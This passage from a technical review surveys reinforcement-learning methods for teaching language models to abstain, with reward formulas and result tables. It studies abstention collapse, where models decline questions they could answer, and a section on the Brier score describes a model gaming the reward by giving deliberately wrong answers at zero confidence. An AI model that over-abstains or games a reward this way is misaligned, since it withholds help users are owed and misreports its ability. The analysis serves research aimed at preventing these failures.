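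KARL deals with them by splitting training into two stages. The first applies a plain correctness reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else) to half of the questions and the adaptive reward to the other half. The second applies the adaptive reward to all questions. After normalisation, the two rewards give identical advantages in any group that contains a correct answer. They differ only when a group contains no correct answer, where the plain reward gives no training signal and the adaptive one encourages abstention. The first stage therefore amounts to ignoring half of the questions that the model fails to solve.

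The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, in percentages. The last three rows change one part of KARL at a time.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Correctness reward only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| KARL, no correctness reward in stage one | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
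| KARL, only correctness reward in stage one | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
| KARL, stage one throughout | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |

Training with the adaptive reward alone gives results close to those of the ternary reward, so most of KARL's gain comes from the first stage. If the first stage uses only the correctness reward, the model stops abstaining completely, and the second stage can't restore abstention because there are no abstentions left to reward. This is the opposite of abstention collapse, and it persists for a similar reason.

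Gao and colleagues present KARL as reducing hallucination without losing accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. But KARL answers 42.7% of questions correctly, 13.6 points fewer than the model trained only for correctness. KARL does show some ability to choose which questions to abstain on. If the correctness-trained model abstained at random on 40.6% of questions, it would get only about 33% right.

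Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more mixed. The model trained with KARL answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% wrongly, while the one trained with the ternary reward answered 11.9% correctly and 5.1% wrongly. KARL's model is far more useful to someone who wants answers, but if each wrong answer cancels a correct one, the ternary reward scores higher, with 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1.

KARL also led to less abstention on other kinds of question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the ternary reward made Llama abstain on 28.1% of questions and cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, Llama abstained on 11.3% and got 62.5% right. KARL avoided the early collapse at all three batch sizes, including 64, where the ternary run had come to abstain on every question.

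A developer can adjust the balance by changing the length of the first stage. As that stage grew from none of training to all of it, accuracy rose steadily from 36.0% to 50.6%. Changing the share of questions with the correctness reward has a less predictable effect. When that share rose from 25% to 75%, the final model abstained on 47.0% of questions instead of 35.5%, even though a larger share should delay abstention. Gao and colleagues do not explain this result.

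### How well one group can test what a model knows

KARL's test makes mistakes in both directions. If a model gets a question right in 20% of its attempts and never abstains, a group of four attempts will contain no correct answer 41% of the time, a group of eight 17% and a group of sixteen 3%. When that happens, the model receives a reward for abstaining on a question it can sometimes answer. The test's result also depends on how often the model abstains. If it abstains half the time on the same question, the chance that a group of eight contains no correct answer rises from 17% to 43%. Abstention can make a question look harder than it is, which leads to more abstention.

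Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. A question the model gets right once in 20 attempts on average will pass as solvable in about a third of groups of eight attempts, and in more than half of groups of sixteen. Every abstention in those groups then counts as an error. Guesses would succeed even more often on multiple-choice questions.

The two mistakes don't cancel, because the advantages differ in size. In a group of eight with a single abstention, the abstention's advantage is +2.65 if all seven attempts fail but only −0.38 if one succeeds. On average over the possible results, training stops encouraging abstention at a success rate of about 33% for groups of four, 22% for groups of eight and 14% for groups of sixteen. These figures are calculated from the GRPO formula and are not published findings. They apply while abstentions are rare. When all but one response in the group is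 an abstention, the threshold is 50% at any group size, as with the fixed rewards. KARL has no setting for how heavily to penalize errors, so the group size partly takes its place.

The experiments only partly match this. With groups of four responses, the model abstained on 56.8% of NaturalQuestions and answered 32.2% correctly, which fits a stricter threshold. But doubling the group from eight responses to sixteen left the results almost unchanged, at 42.2% abstention and 41.8% correct.

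The difficulty of the training questions matters more. Gao and colleagues built a hard set, on which the original model was right about 10% of the time, and an easy set, on which it was right about 90% of the time. Training on the hard set gave nearly the same result as training on the standard data, with 38.6% abstention and 43.0% correct. After training on the easy set, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% wrongly. Almost every group in the easy set contained a correct answer, so the model hardly ever gained by abstaining. Under KARL, the share of groups without a correct answer has the same role as the share of unanswerable questions, and a developer still has to make sure it isn't too small.

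### AWA-RL: a reward based on estimated success

Zhang and colleagues developed AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning) for the search agent that collapsed when abstaining earned a fixed 0.05. A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but the reward for abstaining differs between questions. Before this training begins, the developer runs a version of the agent that doesn't abstain on every training question and estimates its success rate *p*. The base reward for abstaining is

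$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower value makes abstaining less attractive. For a question that the agent gets right 20% of the time, the base reward is 0.8 at a courage of 1 and 0.275 at a courage of 0.2. Answering earns 0.2 on average, so abstaining is much better in the first case and only slightly better in the second. Across all questions, the success rate at which the two choices earn the same falls from 0.5 to about 0.245.

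Zhang and colleagues justify the formula differently, by comparing *p*^γ with 1 − *p*^γ. But an agent that answers earns an average reward of *p*, whatever the courage factor γ. At γ = 0.2, their comparison would favour answering every question, because the 5% floor on *p* keeps *p*^γ above one half.

The estimate stays fixed while the agent improves, but a low courage factor limits the harm this can do. For answering the example question to earn more reward on average than abstaining, the agent would have to reach a success rate of 80% at a courage of 1, but only 27.5% at a courage of 0.2.

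The other half of AWA-RL corrects the reward according to the agent's behaviour on the whole batch. The target abstention rate μ is the average base reward, with a floor of 5%. If the agent abstains on a fraction *a* of the batch, the reward becomes

$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\text{base}} - \dfrac{a-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R_{\text{base}}+1) & \text{if } a \ge \mu\\[2mm] R_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{\mu-a}{\mu}\,(1-R_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } a < \mu \end{cases}$$

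The reward for abstaining falls towards −1 as the abstention rate approaches 100% and rises towards 1 as it approaches zero. Suppose every question in the batch has a 20% success rate and the courage is 0.2, so both the base reward and the target are 0.275. Each abstention then earns 0.74 if the agent abstains on 10% of the batch, and −0.30 if it abstains on 60%. Zhang and colleagues smooth the deviation over successive steps and round it to the nearest tenth, so that random variation between batches doesn't move the reward too much.

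Making the reward for abstaining negative can stop a collapse. Shrinking it to 0.05 made no difference to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions. In the example, once the agent abstains on more than about 43% of the batch, an abstention earns less than a wrong answer, so the same groups push the agent towards answering. However, the correction doesn't identify which abstentions were mistaken, and it works only if the groups include some attempts to answer.

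The results below are percentages averaged over three tests. A courage of 0 gives almost no reason to abstain and serves as the baseline.

| Start | Courage | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 1 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| No cold start | 0.2 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 59.1 |
| No cold start | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| Cold start | 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 73.8 |
| Cold start | 0.25 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 66.4 |
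| Cold start | 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |

None of these runs collapsed, even without a cold start, and abstention rates settled within the first 20 to 30 of the 90 training steps. The best cold-start run, with courage set to 0.2, raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and cut wrong answers by nearly 16 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529.

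After a cold start, AWA-RL has a modest advantage over a fixed reward. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave 48.8% correct with 23.9% abstention, and the AWA-RL run with a similar abstention rate was about two points more accurate. AWA-RL helps more without a cold start, where every positive fixed reward led to collapse. The published comparisons change the base reward and the batch correction together, so they don't show which one prevented collapse.

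Estimating success beforehand requires an extra pass over the training set, which takes a lot of computation for a search agent that may take up to 20 turns on a single question. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile but would like a substitute that needs less. They also warn that the method ties the reward for abstaining to the model's existing weaknesses. If a model is less accurate on questions about minority cultures or less widely spoken languages, training will encourage it to decline those questions, and the people asking them will get fewer answers.

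### Older methods: a coverage target and a changing penalty

AWA-RL's batch correction resembles a method from image classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network to classify images and to choose which ones to classify. The developer sets a target coverage *c*, and the network minimises

$$\text{average loss on the inputs it answers} + \lambda\,\max(0,\;c-\phi)^2$$

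where φ is its actual coverage and λ is 32. At a target of 80%, a network with 70% coverage pays a penalty of 0.32, and one that rejects every image pays about 20. The penalty applies only when coverage is too low, whereas AWA-RL's correction works in both directions.

With only a coverage target, the network could still ignore difficult inputs before it has learned useful features. To prevent this, Geifman and El-Yaniv added a second prediction output, used only in training, that must classify every image. Half of the total loss comes from this output. KARL's correctness reward similarly keeps the model answering while it is still learning what it can answer.

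On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network's error rate was 6.79% when it answered every image and 0.86% when it answered 80% of them (80% coverage). Rejecting images by the confidence of an ordinary classifier gave 1.05% at the same coverage. Networks trained for 70% and 95% coverage answered 77.3% and 91.0% of new images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this mismatch after training by choosing a new cut-off for answering on separate images, which need no labels. With 1,000 such images, their formula puts the true coverage within about 4.3 points of the target with 95% confidence.

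The *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that someone still has to choose the target. It describes a later loss function that makes the target a learned parameter and adds a penalty for setting it low. The developer must then choose the size of that penalty, and so must still judge how much coverage is worth.

For an ideal learner, a coverage target and a fixed reward are two ways of choosing the same trade-off. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, show that the average reward splits into two parts:

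$$J = \alpha\, r + (1-\alpha)\,S$$

Here α is the abstention rate, *r* is the reward for abstaining and *S* is the average reward on the questions that the model answers. Varying *r* moves the best policy along the curve of accuracy against abstention. Chow's rule then applies at every point in a response, so the model should stop once the expected reward for continuing falls below *r*. The two approaches differ in training, however, because a coverage penalty grows as the model abstains more often, while a fixed reward stays the same.

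Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, instead changed the price of abstaining during training. Their deep abstaining classifier has one extra output for abstention. If *q* is the probability of abstaining and *H* the ordinary classification loss over the remaining classes, the network minimises

$$(1-q)\,H + \alpha\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

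where α now sets the penalty for abstaining. If α is too small, the classifier can abstain on everything, and if it is very large, the classifier never abstains. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore began with 20 passes over the data without abstention and recorded the classifier's typical loss. They then set α to 1/64 of the level at which abstaining would stop being attractive, and raised it steadily.

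In one experiment, 10% of the training images had an added smudge and random labels. As soon as abstention became available, the classifier abstained on all but the easiest images. Its abstention rate then fell as α rose and settled at about 10%, with nearly all abstentions on smudged images. When the learning rate later dropped, the classifier began to memorise the random labels, so the timing still needed care.

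A language model in reinforcement learning could not safely follow this schedule, which starts with heavy abstention and relies on a recovery. The image classifier receives the true label for every image, and Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that the loss never pushes down the score of the correct class, even while the classifier abstains. A language model that responds "I don't know" gets no information about the right answer.

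The logarithm in the penalty also helps. It grows without limit, so the push away from abstention approaches α, rather than zero, as *q* approaches 1. The reward and the KL anchor in the previous section did not have this property.

### TIAR: changing the advantage instead of the reward

*TIAR* keeps the ternary reward and adjusts the advantages after GRPO has calculated them. It adds λ(1 − 2*p̂*) to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the fraction of correct answers among the attempts in a group and λ is normally 1. The other advantages are unchanged. The factor 1 − 2*p̂* is the loss that an abstention avoids, 1 − *p̂*, minus the gain that it gives up, *p̂*.

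Simply using 1 − 2*p̂* as the reward for abstaining would also change the advantages of the other responses, because all responses in a group share the same mean and standard deviation. In the group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, it would lower the advantage of each correct answer from 1.60 to 1.48. *TIAR* reports that this version lost 0.76 points of accuracy compared with the ternary reward.

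The table compares the advantage of an abstention in three groups of eight, calculated from the published formulas.

| Group | Ternary | KARL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.65 | +2.65 | +3.65 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.44 | −0.58 | +0.87 |
| 1 correct, 7 abstentions | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

KARL and TIAR both adapt to the question, but they push in opposite directions when the model is sometimes right but more often wrong. KARL treats a question as worth answering if the model can get it right at all, while TIAR requires the model to be right more often than wrong. TIAR's threshold is therefore one half, even though the TIAR paper criticises the ternary reward for fixing it there. TIAR's adjustment is zero at one half and grows on either side, so it pushes the model harder towards the same rule. When every attempt in a group fails, TIAR strengthens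 the push that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse.

The measured gains are small. TIAR had a higher F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, where chance would give 15 or 16. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but this counts any category where either of its two models came first or tied.

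The results also seem noisy across values of λ. Accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, was 54% at λ = 0, 37% at λ = 0.3 and 56% at λ = 0.5. *TIAR* takes this as evidence that a small adjustment destabilises training, but with only one run per setting, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

### Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully

The methods so far change how much an abstention earns. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep its value fixed but change how training combines the outcomes. A correct answer is worth 1, an abstention *c* and a wrong answer 0, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Their method, GracefulRL, doesn't maximise the average of these values. For each question it maximises

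$$(1-c)\log P(\text{correct}) + c\,\log P(\text{not wrong})$$

where "not wrong" includes both correct answers and abstentions. If a model abstains on nearly everything, its probability of a correct answer is close to zero, and the first logarithm becomes very steep there. Arora and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the push away from total abstention doesn't vanish, whereas under the average reward it does. The logarithm has the same effect here as in the deep abstaining classifier.

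The proof concerns exact probabilities, but training has to estimate them from groups of responses. The model still learns nothing from a group that contains only abstentions. GracefulRL should therefore be much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one once the model has almost stopped answering.

The new objective also changes the best policy. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* whenever it attempts a certain question. If *p* is below *c*, always abstaining earns the highest average reward, but the best policy under the new objective is to answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.4, that is 75% of the time. This result follows from the formula and is not a published finding. The incentive to answer is weaker in practice, because groups without a correct answer encourage only abstention. Still, the objective protects against collapse partly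 by making the model keep trying questions it would learn to decline under the reward alone.

Arora and colleagues first compared the methods on a maze task, in which a small network could head for a distant goal or a safe square nearby. With RLOO, the algorithm that Che and colleagues used, the network always chose the safe square when that square was worth 0.3 or more and almost never did when it was worth 0.1. Setting the square's value to a fraction of the current success rate worked better, but GracefulRL gave more successes and fewer errors.

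They then trained two small Qwen3 models on maths problems. With RLOO and *c* = 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model came to abstain on every training problem. This bears on the question that Che and colleagues' experiments left open, because the model could reason before deciding. Reasoning first evidently doesn't guarantee protection against the collapse. With GracefulRL, the same model was answering 21% of problems correctly and declining 58% by the end of training.

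For their main experiments, Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of *c*: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In each prompt, they described the level in words instead of giving the number. At 0, they told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and at 0.8, to be careful and avoid guessing. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, except that the model has to learn which level each phrase stands for. The experiments don't show whether the model would respond sensibly to a level or wording it hadn't seen in training.

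On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the larger, four-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly at the most optimistic level and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. Few abstention experiments reduce errors so much with so small a loss of correct answers. But the cautious model still fell short of its target. A model that answered only when it was more than 80% sure, as *c* = 0.8 requires, would be right more than 80% of the time. This one solved at most about 18% of the problems, so no more than two thirds of its answers were right.

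The prompts also affected abstention on questions outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, the average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, while an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. However, a model can get a high F1 by abstaining indiscriminately, since always abstaining scores 0.667 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

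The last experiment used Minesweeper, where the safe outcome was to avoid every mine without finishing the board. A higher value for the safe outcome sometimes increased success as well.

| Method | *c* | Finished the board | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
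| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model trained only for success hit most of its mines late in the game, when finishing had become unlikely and a risky move carried no penalty. Arora and colleagues suggest that a reward for staying safe led the model to positions from which it could finish more easily. If so, the benefit depends on the task having several steps, so that the model can be cautious at one move and still succeed later, which it can't do when it answers a single question with "I don't know".

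## Training a confidence report and abstaining only at deployment

Every method so far lets the model abstain during training, then tries to keep it from abstaining too often. A developer can instead remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a probability *c* that its answer is right. After training, the developer chooses a threshold, and the deployed system shows the answer if *c* is above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise.

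If a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, the best confidence threshold is still λ/(1 + λ). Suppose three answers have reported confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At λ = 1 the system shows the first two, and at λ = 4.5 it shows only the first. The developer can change the penalty without retraining the model. But the system has to work out an answer even to the questions it will decline, which takes a lot of computation for something like a search agent.

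### The Brier score

The threshold is useful only if the reports are accurate probabilities, so training has to reward accurate reports. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. It is the squared difference between the report and the outcome,

$$(Y-c)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. With a report of 0.9, a correct answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81.

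Take a question that the model gets right 30% of the time. If it reports 0.3, its average cost is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 costs 0.57 on average, and reporting 0 costs 0.30. In general, if *q* is the true probability of success, the average cost is

$$q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$$

The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *c* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score. Many natural penalties are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, and the true probability were 0.3, reporting 0.3 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 0 only 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its doubt.

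The Brier score also avoids the vanishing gradient that keeps a collapsed model from recovering. As a reward, it is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², and its expected value changes with the report *c* at a rate of 2(*q* − *c*), so the gradient is largest when the report is most wrong. If the model reports 0 on a question it gets right 90% of the time, the rate is 1.8, close to its maximum of 2.

This protection depends on a score that distinguishes between reports even below the threshold. A developer might give all of those reports the same score, treating 0.2 and 0.6 alike, because the system would abstain either way. When Che and colleagues simulated this, the learned confidence moved to the threshold, and the deployed system never did better than with the full score.

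### Why the Brier score needs a correctness reward

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0 confidence. If it reports its confidence accurately, it earns an average reward of 0.79 at a success rate of 30%, 0.84 at 20% and 1 at 0%. On hard questions, the model therefore earns more reward by answering less accurately and lowering its reported confidence to match.

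To prevent this, the developer adds a reward α for a correct answer:

$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The expected reward is α*q* + 1 − *q*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *q*)*c*². Differentiating with respect to *q*, with the report held fixed, gives the incentive to be more accurate:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial q} = \alpha - 1 + 2c$$

With no correctness reward and an accurate report of 0.3, this is −0.4, so training pushes accuracy down. With α = 2 it is +1.6, so training pushes accuracy up. The correctness reward doesn't change the best report, because α*Y* doesn't contain *c*.

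The weight α has to exceed 1 because, when the report is close to 0, a correct answer earns only about α − 1 more than a wrong one. At α = 1 and a report of 0, a correct answer earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and a wrong answer earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the reward does not favor the correct answer. If the success rate rises from 0 to 10% and the reports stay accurate, the average reward rises by only 0.01 at α = 1, compared with 0.11 at α = 2.

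*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses a weight of exactly one (α = 1) and proves that the most accurate answer still has the highest expected reward. This is compatible with the stricter condition because the reward still rises with accuracy at this weight, though very slowly when accuracy is near zero.

Some proper scores can't be repaired this way. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log *c* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Because this penalty has no upper limit, no finite weight removes the incentive to be wrong on the hardest questions. At a weight of one, an attempt with an accurate report beats a deliberately wrong answer only if it has more than about a 65% chance of success. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this on a toy task, guessing which of five options would be drawn next after at most five earlier draws. The prompt allowed an invalid answer with a confidence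 of 0. Under the logarithmic score, the model gave that invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while under the Brier score it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse but was slightly less accurate.

### RLCR: confidence in words

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which trains a model to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer and then state its confidence. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation and without a KL anchor. The training set held 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither.

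The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

| Training and source of confidence | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other data | AUROC, other data |
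|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's own probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining, stated | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Brier score only, stated | 0.0% | 0.00 | none | 0.00 | none |
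| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets it was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, but its calibration error was still large, at 0.21. The run with only the Brier score shows that this score does give the model an incentive to be wrong. The run began with the model that was 63% accurate and ended with empty or trivial answers and a confidence of 0. When the experimenters applied the same score only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

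The comparison with the model trained on the abstention reward is less fair. That model never learned to state a confidence, and it was told not to abstain during the test, so the result doesn't show how well it chooses which questions to decline.

Abstention also requires confidence reports that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which low calibration error does not guarantee. A model that reported 62% on every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, only modestly worse than RLCR's 0.21. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. In a second experiment, on maths, a separate classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR's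 clearest advantage is on unfamiliar kinds of question, where its reports ranked answers better than any of the alternatives did.

### Reports on the mix that caused collapse

RLCR's training data were not designed to make models collapse into always abstaining, but Che and colleagues tested the confidence report on the mostly hard mix of questions that had caused this collapse in their models. They used the same algorithm and a correctness weight of two, and replaced the penalty of 4.5 with a confidence threshold of 82%.

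In the simulations where the model trained to abstain ended up answering nothing, the system that used a confidence report came close to the best possible policy. With a good internal signal, it answered 44.2% of questions, compared with 46.9% under the best policy. With a moderate signal, it answered 24.6%, compared with 25.9%.

Coverage here is the share of easy questions, those the model gets right more than 90% of the time, for which its confidence report is above the threshold. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 in three runs. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The system would still withhold about a fifth of the answers that the model knows, but the model trained to abstain had withheld nearly all of them. Requiring an answer to every question during training probably also helped accuracy, because the model kept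 trying hard questions and was rewarded when it succeeded.

The fall in Brier error is weaker evidence than it looks. The starting accuracy of 0.43 is close to the whole mix's average, so the accuracy and error figures probably include the hard questions. If both cover the same questions, a constant report of 0.69 would score 0.214 at the end of training, slightly better than the trained reports. The reports did vary, since a constant 0.69 would have put every question below the threshold, but the variation did not improve the overall score.

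A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier error of 0.05. Che and colleagues conclude that the small model's difficulty came from reading its confidence, not from the training method. The larger model didn't collapse, but at 94% accuracy, showing every answer would already be worthwhile under a penalty of 4.5. The run therefore barely tests whether the reports can be used to identify which answers to withhold.

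### Whether stated confidence follows correctness

Che and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of the question, and used its output as the confidence report instead of asking the model to state one. Their argument about the gradient applies to this kind of number. The model samples a confidence in words, just as it samples an abstention, so a model that wrote "0" every time would rarely sample another value and would learn little from the score. Che and colleagues consider this problem harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident. RLCR's results fit that view, since its stated confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

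Stated confidence also may not measure correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The calibrated probability that a model assigned to its chosen option showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without reasoning, this probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence on a labelled scale.

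The gap alone proves little, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will make choices that closely match its confidence, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how readily the model commits to an answer, separate from the evidence for that answer. This test is less conclusive for reasoning models, whose final option probabilities capture little of their uncertainty. In four of the seven available comparisons, their stated confidence predicted correctness better than their option probabilities did.

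Measuring confidence with a probe instead of the model's stated confidence doesn't fully solve the problem. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the model's internal state just after its answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66.

The best reply is that Kumaran tested released models, whereas RLCR trains a model by scoring each confidence it states against whether its answer was correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this training raised the AUROC of stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.69. Stated confidence therefore tracked correctness better, but a good deal of error remained. A natural next test would be to train stated confidence on Che and colleagues' mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, where neither RLCR nor a verbal report has yet been tried.

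### One score for two kinds of question

An unanswerable question has no correct answer, so every attempt counts as wrong and the accurate confidence report is 0. In principle, the same score and threshold can then cover both unanswerable questions and questions beyond the model's knowledge. But a model's confidence may be no lower for an invented answer than for an ordinary mistake.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on a balanced sample of answerable and unanswerable factual questions. Wagner measured confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer. Classifiers trained on these measures separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated answerable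 from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

Much of that near-perfect result comes from the wording of the questions. A classifier based only on which words a question contained reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. Internal states scored 0.69 to 0.73 there, while answer confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, which is close to chance.

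A system that abstains on both unanswerable questions and questions it would get wrong doesn't need to tell them apart, as long as both score lower than the questions it answers correctly. But ordinary confidence separates them from those questions too weakly for this to work well. Wagner set limits on how many unanswerable questions and how many wrong answers a system could let through. Under those limits, a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 of 16 correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12, and a single score trained on both signals kept 13. So a single score can cover both kinds of question if it is trained on both signals, although 16 answers are far too few to rank the last two methods. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the two thresholds met the limits but the combined score did not.

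Two scores also let the system choose between saying "I don't know" and correcting the user. Someone who asks a question with a false assumption needs the correction. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. When he gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged, the model objected to 42% and 14%, respectively.

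### How the training mix shifts the report

Training with the Brier score teaches a model to report its probability of being right on the training mix, so an unrepresentative mix distorts the report just as it distorts a trained decision to abstain. Suppose the wording of a question gives no clue whether it has an answer, and the model gets 80% of the answerable questions right. If half the questions are unanswerable in training but only 5% are among users, the accurate report is 0.4 in training and 0.76 in deployment.

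A developer can correct a confidence report after training, but a single number may not hold enough information to do so accurately. Suppose a model reports 0.4 for two questions, and only one of them is certain to have an answer. The model gets that one right 40% of the time, so its true probability stays at 0.4 when the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions changes, while the true probability for the other question shifts. Any correction that adjusts both reports equally must be wrong for at least one of them. With separate estimates of whether a question has an answer and whether the model would get it right, the developer can adjust the first estimate for the new share of answerable questions and multiply the two. This is a further reason to keep the estimates separate, though the figures here are illustrative and not published results.

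The balance of answerable and unanswerable training questions matters less when the model can tell from the prompt that information is missing. Two thirds of RLCR's training questions lacked at least one necessary paragraph, while the HotpotQA test questions included every necessary paragraph. A model that had learned only its average success rate in training would have reported far too little confidence on the test, but the calibration error was 0.03, so the reports evidently depended on the paragraphs supplied. The error rose to 0.21 on the six other datasets, where the clues to whether the model could answer were different.

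A deployed system could still decline every question if the mix were hard enough and the signal poor. On Che and colleagues' mix, a report that had learned only the initial average would be 43% for every question, below the 82% threshold. To the user, this would look the same as an abstention collapse. But the model would still answer each question before the threshold was applied, so the developer could check its answers and reports on a sample of users' questions, then recalibrate the report or lower the threshold without retraining the model.

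## Setting the data mix, the reward and the starting point together

A developer who keeps abstention in training has to choose the share of unanswerable questions, the rewards and the starting model. They can sometimes change one of these instead of another, but which substitutions work depends on the training algorithm.

### Doubling the reward or doubling the questions

Suppose that question *i* appears *n*ᵢ times in the training set and that *J*ᵢ is the model's expected reward on it. Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, moves the model in the direction

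$$\sum_i n_i\,\nabla J_i$$

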